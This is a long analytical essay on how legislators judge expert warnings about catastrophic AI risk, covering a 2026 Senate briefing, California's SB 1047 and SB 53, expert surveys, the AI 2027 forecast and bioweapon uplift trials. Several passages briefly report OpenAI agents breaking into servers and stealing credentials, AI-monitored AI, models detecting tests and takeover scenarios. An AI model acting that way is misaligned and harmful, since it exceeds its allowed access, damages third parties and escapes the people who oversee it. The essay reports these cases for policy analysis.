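Sanders mentioned Coxon's post in the letter inviting senators to a private briefing the following week. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, names the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had one hour, from 4 to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 16 September.

No AI company sent a speaker to the briefing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums of 2023, where executives told senators what rules they could accept. It describes the three speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. They have no known direct financial stake, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for such rules.

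Sanders had also chosen three people who were certain to warn about AI. Hinton had been doing so for three years. Tegmark had told the April panel that the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably "a lot higher than 20%". Cotra had written in 2022 that unchecked development would probably lead to an AI takeover. Senators could therefore learn very little from the witnesses' agreement. Cotra's account of what OpenAI's agents had done was more useful, because other investigators had also examined those events and could dispute it.

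Both senators and representatives attended. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, drawing on NBC News reporting. Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to establish safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, he told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down", and he called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

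The comparison gave legislators a familiar disaster to think of, but it overstated the damage done by OpenAI's agents. Chernobyl killed people and made a region uninhabitable, while the agents broke into dozens of servers and took data and credentials. Hinton presumably meant that a small accident can reveal a design that will fail again on a larger scale. That argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on the damage being similar.

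Members' comments after the session matched their existing views. Таралеж's *Нобелов лауреат предупреди*, a Bulgarian report based on NBC's, reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the situation crazy and like science fiction, and insisted that people must control AI, not the reverse. Sanders spoke of a growing sense of urgency among members. He was badly placed to judge the mood of Congress, because he had organised the session and all but one of the senators in the room were from his side of the chamber.

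Kennedy came closest to acting on the warning. That evening he tried to get the Senate to approve a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down a rogue system, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Kennedy had discussed the bill in an interview the day before, so Hinton didn't inspire it. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), an account of the evening from the conservative site RedState, quotes Kennedy as saying, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything."

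The briefing produced no transcript, and nobody testified under oath. The Next Web suggests that privacy relieves members of the pressure to perform for cameras, which may make it easier for a senator to ask a basic question. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to closed sessions, drawing on the 2023 forums. They argue that neither the press nor the public could assess what the executives told senators, and that the public gained little understanding of the proposals. They run a policy centre that wants more public participation, but their objection applies equally to scientists whose message they might like better. An expert who disagreed with Hinton could respond only to what Hinton told reporters.

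Two weeks later, on 30 September, senators on a Homeland Security subcommittee publicly questioned Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI companies' models. He told them that AI agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days, and worked too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies were using AI to monitor AI. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators backed his call for companies to disclose more about such incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do. Painter is far less famous than Hinton, but senators could check his claims, and a member who thought extinction far-fetched could still support his request.

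### What builders of AI can and cannot know

Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn. But a prediction about extinction also depends on how fast companies improve their models, whether governments react and how people use the technology, and a Nobel Prize in physics doesn't make him an expert on any of these. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton himself admits experts are guessing at the odds.

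Guesses differ considerably even among people on the same side. If the risk is more than 10% in one decade, as Hubinger thinks, and stays constant, it comes to more than 27% over three decades, which is above Hinton's range of 10–20% for the same period. Either could be right, but a senator should not treat either number as a measurement.

Scientific knowledge is also a poor guide to what a law should contain. Hinton recommended legislation requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, according to Fourlis. He can explain why a capable system might try to avoid being switched off, but a lawyer drafting the law has to decide which systems it covers, who may order a shutdown and what happens to a hospital that relies on the model. Legislators may assume that a famous scientist who endorses a bill has considered these questions, though often he has had no reason to.

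Defenders of scientists as witnesses can answer that nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so a legislator who ignores the people building AI has no better forecasters to turn to. Governments also prepare for wars and pandemics on the basis of informed guesses. The most useful part of the builders' testimony is about the present. Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to know, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". A senator can take that seriously without accepting his 10% estimate, and can ask the company to show her any plan it does have.

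Sceptics also have reason to discount what company staff say because warnings make the products seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares in September 2026, and an investor who believes AI could overthrow humanity may also believe it can do an accountant's job. Employees who own shares would gain from that impression even if they did not intend to create it.

Coxon insisted that the fears were "not a marketing stunt", but he would say that whether or not it was true. The insiders' own statements are better evidence. A company that wanted to impress investors would describe its future systems as immensely powerful and under control. Hubinger said the opposite about control, and a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could quote him against his employer for years. Marketing explains chief executives' vague remarks about the power of AI much better than it explains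 an admission like this.

Employees of AI companies can sincerely hold the same mistaken view. People who think superintelligence is far off or easy to control have less reason to join a safety team at Anthropic, and those who join work with colleagues who share their fears. A legislator could correct for this by asking engineers who work on ordinary products at the same companies, or researchers who left for reasons unrelated to safety. They have seen many of the same models and have less reason to expect a catastrophe.

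## Expert disagreement, failed predictions and overstated evidence

Company insiders who work together can share a mistake, so a legislator who hears their warnings has good reason to consult someone else. She can easily find an equally distinguished scientist who disagrees. She may also discover that a witness's earlier prediction failed, or that a study the witness relies on found less than the witness claimed. Both people who warn about catastrophic AI risk and people who dismiss it have lost credibility in all these ways.

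### The scientists' quarrel over SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause catastrophic harm, take precautions and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued those who neglected these duties. According to Wiener's office, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. In California, sponsoring a bill means helping to write and promote it.

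Some of the best-known AI scientists argued publicly about the bill over nine days that August. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who built the image collection that helped start the present era of AI, opposed it. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected that no developer can predict every use of a model, so the threat of liability would make developers defensive. She thought the shutdown requirement would scare programmers away from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and that universities, which depend on such models, would suffer. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

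A day later Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks, and that its $100 million threshold exempted nearly all start-ups. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but thought some could emerge within years. They added that if the dangers really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would still have to pay for tests and lawyers even if the dangers turned out to be imaginary.

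Bengio (2024) then replied directly to Li and praised her science. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, wrote that Li's description did not fit his understanding of the bill and that she offered too little by way of an alternative, although his scepticism might have suggested that he would side with her. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, opposed the bill. Scientists' views on how powerful AI would become were therefore a poor guide to their views on the bill. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* stated that its signatories held differing views of the risks but agreed that Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill.

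Part of the dispute was about what the bill required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that opponents misdescribed several provisions, including the scope of the "kill switch". Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so nobody could have deleted a model from a student's computer. A stronger version of Li's concern about open-source AI is that a company afraid of liability might stop releasing its models at all. Legislators could settle the dispute about the text by reading the bill, but nobody could tell them how companies would respond.

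Members of Congress cited the scientific uncertainty as a reason to oppose the bill. Zoe Lofgren led a group of eight California Democrats in the House who opposed it (Roll Call, 2024). In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she argued that researchers did not yet have the standard tests a developer would need to confirm that a model could cause "critical harm". She also thought the bill focused on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (KQED).

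Lofgren's point about missing tests was strong, and the bill's supporters never fully answered it. But opponents overstated evidence too. Another letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, addressed to the speaker of the state assembly, said that rigorous statistics had "debunked" a claim about language models. It cited a 2023 paper on emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The paper showed that many of the sudden jumps depend on how researchers score the tests. It did not show that models stop improving or rule out that they could become dangerous gradually.

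### From the veto to SB 53

According to Bustamante, the state assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the senate by 30 to 9, after Wiener removed a proposed regulator and the penalty for perjury. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry against the bill. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition that included the institute and the trade group NetChoice asked for a veto.

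Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their cost and computing power, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of where AI was heading.

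He did not mention that scientists disagreed, so it is unclear how much their disagreement mattered. The industry's opposition would probably have been a problem for him anyway. But the disagreement did give him a respectable reason to refuse, because Li and Hinton took opposite sides and he could reject the bill without rejecting science. Asking for more evidence can also be a way to delay. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco and oil companies had done this for decades, and that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether.

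Newsom at least commissioned the evidence he said he wanted. He asked Li to lead an expert group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Supporters of the bill had reason to be wary, since Li and a16z, an investor in her start-up, had both opposed it. But the group asked people with very different views to review its draft, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many claims about extinction. Deborah Raji, who had worried in 2023 that catastrophic risk was crowding out other issues, helped write the report.

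*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It accepted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, with some expecting it to be decades away and others within months. But it argued that governments need not wait to observe harm before acting, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. It therefore favored policies that produce evidence as well as safety. It recommended that companies publish more about their testing, that outsiders be able to check it, that employees who report dangers be protected, and that someone collect reports of accidents.

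This was a practical way to handle the disagreement, because people who think the risk is tiny and people who think it is large can both support a rule that would show which of them is right, as long as the burden is small.

The group also reported that the evidence had changed since the veto. By mid-2025 several companies had said that their models were close to giving meaningful help with weapons, and researchers had found models that could often tell when they were being tested. In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton and their co-signatories had predicted that it would become more evident "within a year" that rejecting the bill was a mistake. The growth in capability supported their prediction, but no catastrophe had occurred, so Li had no reason to concede.

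Wiener's next bill, SB 53, sought to implement the group's recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue over $500 million |
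| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Required and public, but the developer chooses its own standards |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on these risks |

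California's SB 53, now law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with weapons, crimes an AI system commits without supervision, and a model evading its developer's control.

The expert group explains only part of the new law. It had recommended outside checks, but to satisfy opponents, legislators removed a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The group mainly changed who supported the bill. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a statement in which Li and her two colleagues said the law moved California towards their principle of "trust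 but verify". Li's endorsement mattered more to Newsom than another from Bengio would have, because she had opposed the earlier bill.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles dispute

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. The interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The California group relied on the first full edition for its account of the risks, so the assessment has had some influence on law.

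The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) promised to treat disagreement "with intellectual honesty" and included a page for differing views. The 2025 edition acknowledged that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (quoted in Knott, *2025 AI Safety Report*). It separated harms with established evidence, such as scams and biased decisions, from those with growing but unclear evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control. It also reported that experts expected future progress to be anything from slow to extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view.

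The 2026 edition has more than 30 writers. Specialists read early drafts, followed by senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. The writers decide which comments to accept, whereas governments approve the summary of the UN's climate assessments line by line. Bengio's arrangement protects the text from diplomats, but it also lets a government nominate an expert without committing itself to anything in the report. The United States had a representative on the panel in 2024 but does not appear in the 2026 list.

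The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no policy recommendations. It states that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, defined as a situation with no clear way to regain control, but are improving in relevant areas. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Legislators on either side can quote these passages, which is a sign of fairness but also limits how much the passages can change anyone's mind.

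One criticism of the method is that "experts disagree" may describe an even split or two dissenters in a hundred, and the contributors do not publish a count. Another is that the chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the world's best-known advocates of caution, and Mila, the institute he founded, shares the secretariat with the British government's AI Security Institute. Bengio tries to keep his roles separate. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued as a researcher, not as chair, that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. The contributors are also not all on one side, since the advisers include Hinton and Russell but also Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who are both sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts.

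The choice of subject is harder to defend as neutral. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues explain that these risks are the most uncertain and that a United Nations panel covers the wider effects. This division is sensible, but someone who reads only this report will see catastrophic risks take up a larger share of it than they did a year earlier, without any finding that they had become more important.

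An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What surveys of experts measure

A survey can supply the count that Bengio's report lacks. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of the technology since 2016 and published its latest round in September 2026. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers shows particularly well how question wording can affect answers, because it randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about extinction.

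| What the AI had to cause: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Through future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Through future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The third version has the highest figure, although it should have the lowest or at most equal the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity. People seem to judge an outcome more probable when a cause is named because they can imagine it more easily, as psychologists have found with many other subjects. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. An advocate can truthfully tell a senator that the typical expert puts the risk at 5%, 10% or 19%, depending on the version and the average he chooses. All three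 versions also include disempowerment, which campaigners and journalists often leave out when they quote the results.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the risk at 10% or more. If no non-respondents agreed with them, that would be 6 to 8% of everyone invited. The true share is surely higher, but people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, and it is impossible to tell from the responses alone how much more willing they are.

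The wording of a question also affects the dates experts forecast. In the same survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement. A politician who heard only the first date would get a very different idea of how soon to act from one who heard only the second.

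The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, an AI must do better than leading professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

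In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The groups debated for months but hardly changed their estimates. The institute also asked members of the public about such risks. Their typical estimate was a few per cent when they answered in percentages, but below one in a million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events.

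Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such numbers. They argue that forecasters can estimate the risk of a flood from past floods, but that there are no past extinctions by AI and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. The surveys partly support them, since a change of wording can double the answer or divide it by thousands. Yet a government that ignores the numbers must still decide how much to spend on precautions, and that decision will imply that the risk is above or below some level. The surveys are better evidence for the modest claim that a large minority of AI researchers do not regard the danger as absurd.

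### Two sceptics

Journalists quote LeCun and Marcus more often than any other critics of catastrophe warnings, but the two men's views differ. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build AI that learns how the physical world works. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy, quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI. If he is right, laws to stop present systems from becoming superintelligent target the wrong technology. He now has a commercial interest in this view, though he held it for years before he started the company.

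Marcus also doubts that language models reason reliably. That September he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounted to AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* (2026) in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. But he has long called for stronger regulation, because he thinks companies are selling unreliable systems to millions of people. If a legislator invites Marcus to rebut a warning about superintelligence, he may tell her that superintelligence is far off but that she should still pass the safety bill.

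### Predictions with a date

Hinton's critics often cite his 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists and struggle to find enough. Hinton later acknowledged that he had spoken too broadly. The error shows that a pioneer of neural networks can misjudge how quickly a profession will change. This matters when assessing his forecasts about society, but much less when assessing his explanation of how the networks learn.

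The best-known warning with specific dates is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, they kill most of humanity in 2030. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether America could pause if AI got out of control, he replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause. *AI 2027* had reached the vice-president, but he drew his own conclusion from the race with China that it describes.

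Early in 2026 the authors graded their forecasts for 2025. On the numerical measures, AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. For example, they had expected the best AI agents to solve 85% of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best published result that summer was about 75%. They later raised their estimate of overall progress to nearer 75% of the predicted pace.

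The story covers the 32 months from its publication to December 2027. If the graded pace held, the same events would take 49 months at 65% of the story's speed, ending in spring 2029, or 43 months at 75%, ending in autumn 2028. For a legislature that needs two years to pass a law, the delay changes little. But these dates assume that the rest of the story is right. A grade for 2025 is almost no evidence about the story's most important step, in which AI speeds up AI research enormously, because that step was still to come.

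Some of the analysis supporting AI 2027 was also weak. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal showed that its main timing model gave early dates almost regardless of the data put into it. Its authors accepted several of his points and revised the model. They deserve credit for that, but people who had read the story in April were unlikely to read the correction.

Opponents declared the forecast wrong before 2027 arrived. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then at the White House, said that the "doomer narratives" had failed. When Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to later dates that winter, newspapers reported that he had postponed the end of humanity. Few explained that 2027 had been his single most likely year and that his median estimate had been later.

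Putting a date on a prediction is risky for an advocate, but a legislator can't check a warning without one. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a group understands AI progress. If it does, its forecast for next year has a 60% chance of coming true. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio | Her 50% trust in the group becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The dated forecast comes true | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 | 86% |
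| The dated forecast fails | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 | 31% |
| The group only warned that AI "could" escape control one day | 1 | 50% |

If a group never says when it expects something to happen, its prediction can't be proved wrong. That is safer for the group but doesn't help a politician judge the prediction. Some warnings include a deadline and still can't be tested. Hinton told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year" to establish safeguards, but nobody will be able to tell in September 2027 whether the time to do so has run out.

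Advocates can limit the damage a wrong date does to their credibility by giving a range with probabilities and making many small forecasts instead of one large one. If someone has made 40 predictions about next year's models and got 30 right, one miss won't destroy their record. The difficulty is getting politicians' attention, because a table of probabilities would probably not have reached the vice-president.

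### Forecasts by sceptics that failed

Sceptics have made the opposite error at least as clearly. In January 2022 LeCun predicted that no text-trained model, however large, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it, because he believed that nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that a right answer in words is different from understanding the physical world, but the models succeeded at the example he had predicted they would fail.

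In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Bengio and colleagues record that AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters were the group least worried about extinction, so their error weakens the case for preferring their 0.38% estimate of that risk to the experts' 3%. It doesn't show that 3% is right, because people can underestimate how fast AI learns mathematics and still be correct that it won't kill everyone.

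The Forecasting Research Institute, which collected the 2050 date, has since written that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Legislators who find that date reassuring should know about this doubt.

### Can a chatbot help a novice make a biological weapon?

People can overstate evidence without making a prediction. In 2023, the possibility that chatbots would help untrained people make biological weapons became the standard example of a near-term catastrophe.

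The early evidence was thin. In a classroom exercise at MIT that spring, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and obtained information that their teachers considered worrying. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots added anything to what was already online. Policy papers still cited it, including a GovAI paper on the dangers of releasing powerful models openly. In November 2023, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn reviewed such citations and criticized the lack of a comparison group.

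Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more careful about timing when he testified to senators in July 2023. He said AI systems at the time could supply only some of the missing knowledge, but might supply all of it within two to three years and allow many more people to carry out a large attack. Legislators could therefore check his forecast between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

RAND ran the first well-known comparison. Its interim report, in October 2023, described chatbots offering guidance that could help someone plan an attack, and newspapers reported this as a finding that AI could help terrorists. In the final study, published in January 2024, twelve teams of three people each spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, and none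 of the plans was workable.

RAND's result was good reason to distrust the previous autumn's headlines. It did not show that chatbots gave no help, because twelve teams are too few to detect a moderate effect. OpenAI tested 100 people the same month and found small gains from GPT-4 that could have been due to chance. Both studies also measured only what people could write down, and building a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

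Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The tasks stood in for the skills a weapon-maker would need. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With so few successes in either group, the main comparison was unlikely to detect a benefit unless it was very large. The secondary results, by contrast, slightly favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on one of them 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 (a substantial benefit).

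Advocates on either side can easily misuse this trial. A result of four people against five is too small to support the claim that AI gives novices no help with biology, and the claim that AI raises success by 40% omits the possibility of no effect. The trial counts against the strong claim made in 2023 that a chatbot could lead an untrained person through the whole process. It also shows that written tests reveal little about practical ability. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3, a model from the same period, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such a test.

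Developers have become more worried in their own assessments as their models have improved. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. A politician who repeats this as "Anthropic found that its model helps terrorists" overstates the evidence, because Anthropic said only that its testing had not settled the question. The companies may still have been right to act, since safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

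Anthropic went further in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), judging that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This claim differs from the 2023 one because it concerns groups that already have money and skill. By then, Amodei's two to three years were almost over, and neither the trial nor his own company's assessment had shown that AI could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon.

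Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models, so legislators have to rely on either a careful experiment with outdated systems or the developers' judgement of the current ones. They could ask researchers to repeat the trial before each major release, but the first one took a summer to run and another six months to publish, and by then companies had replaced the models it tested.

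## Opinion polls, public campaigns and election spending

Legislators who can't tell which scientists are right about AI can still act on what their voters think. Groups that warn about catastrophic AI risk therefore also try to influence legislators through the public, as do the companies and investors who oppose their proposals. Both sides pay for polls to show that voters agree with them, run campaigns to win over more voters, and spend money in elections so that politicians expect to gain or lose votes over AI.

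This route works only if legislators pay attention to what voters think, and the evidence on that is mixed. Most of the state legislators in Kalla's field experiment did not care to learn what the public thought. But Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of a poll of their own districts about a spending proposal. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote as their constituents wanted. A national poll about AI probably has less effect, because it usually neither reports opinion in the legislator's own district nor concerns a bill she is about to vote on.

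### How wording shapes a poll

In 2025 two organisations used polls to ask Americans to weigh the speed of AI development against safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned one and published it alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Gallup, an independent polling company, conducted the other.

| | Future of Life Institute | Gallup |
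|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 25 April to 5 May 2025 |
| Sample | 2,000 US adults | 3,128 US adults |
| Subject | Superhuman AI | AI in general |
| Cautious answer | Don't develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or never develop it: 64% | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% |
| Fast answer | Fast development without regulation: 5% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules: 9% |

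Both polls found that very few Americans want companies to develop AI as fast as they can. The cautious answers are harder to compare. Gallup's 80% includes anyone who prefers some rules to fewer rules, and some of them may want nothing stricter than a data protection law. The institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it after a successful safety test, so campaigners who cite it as support for a permanent ban overstate that support.

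Neither question mentions a serious downside of caution, such as losing a technological lead to China or waiting longer for a new medicine. A June 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute did mention competition. It contrasted moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI with a "careful, controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. About three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Because that option also promised protection from terrorists and adversaries, the result is weak evidence of how much speed people would give up for safety.

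Gallup's poll also had a sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China in technology. The group had no obvious reason to want a poll to find that 80% of the public would accept slower progress, which makes the result more convincing. Advocates still use it, including Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. He said after the 2026 midterms that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development.

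A poll can also be accurate but measure something other than what its sponsor discusses. Three weeks after the midterms, the advocacy group Climate Power published an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centres, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports. Such an advantage shows which party voters prefer on an issue, but not that the issue led anyone to vote for that party, because a voter who is angry about prices may prefer the Democrats on everything else too.

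### Support and salience

Salience is how much an issue influences a person's vote. For years, about nine in ten Americans have told pollsters they support background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has never required them, partly because the issue is more salient to the minority who object. Support for AI rules could be just as broad and still not lead to legislation.

Pollsters usually measure an issue's salience by asking people how important it is to their vote. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterms, while 84% said the same of the economy. For this poll, Pew surveyed 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October (Hartig, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*).

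Fewer voters rate AI as important when a poll uses a stronger word. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) reports this alongside the finding that nine in ten considered the cost of living "crucial" or "major". This comparison understates AI's relative importance because the second figure combines two answers and the first covers only one. About half of voters called high prices crucial, roughly twice the share for AI. AI also scored about half as high as the economy in Pew's survey.

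A quarter of the electorate is still a large share for an issue that hardly featured in the 2022 midterms. But respondents can call as many issues crucial as they like without giving anything up. Politicians would learn more if pollsters asked voters whether they would abandon their usual party over AI.

### Campaigns aimed at the public

Advocacy groups also try to show legislators the public's concern between elections, most simply by helping constituents write to them. ControlAI's supporters sent more than 10,000 emails asking legislators to sign a general statement, but few signed as a result. Contact from constituents has worked better elsewhere. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned Michigan legislators to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage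 points. Unlike ControlAI's supporters, the callers asked for a vote on a specific bill.

Books reach far fewer people than advertisements, but they can hold a reader's attention for hours and give journalists a reason to interview the author. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, has interviewed Yudkowsky about whether anyone can stop an "AI apocalypse". Nobody has published a measure of how the book changed readers' views, and many buyers were probably already worried about AI.

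Protests about catastrophic AI risk have been small. In June 2025 PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office. It accused the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter. PauseAI coordinated the letter, so its direct contact with parliamentarians may explain the signatures better than the demonstration does.

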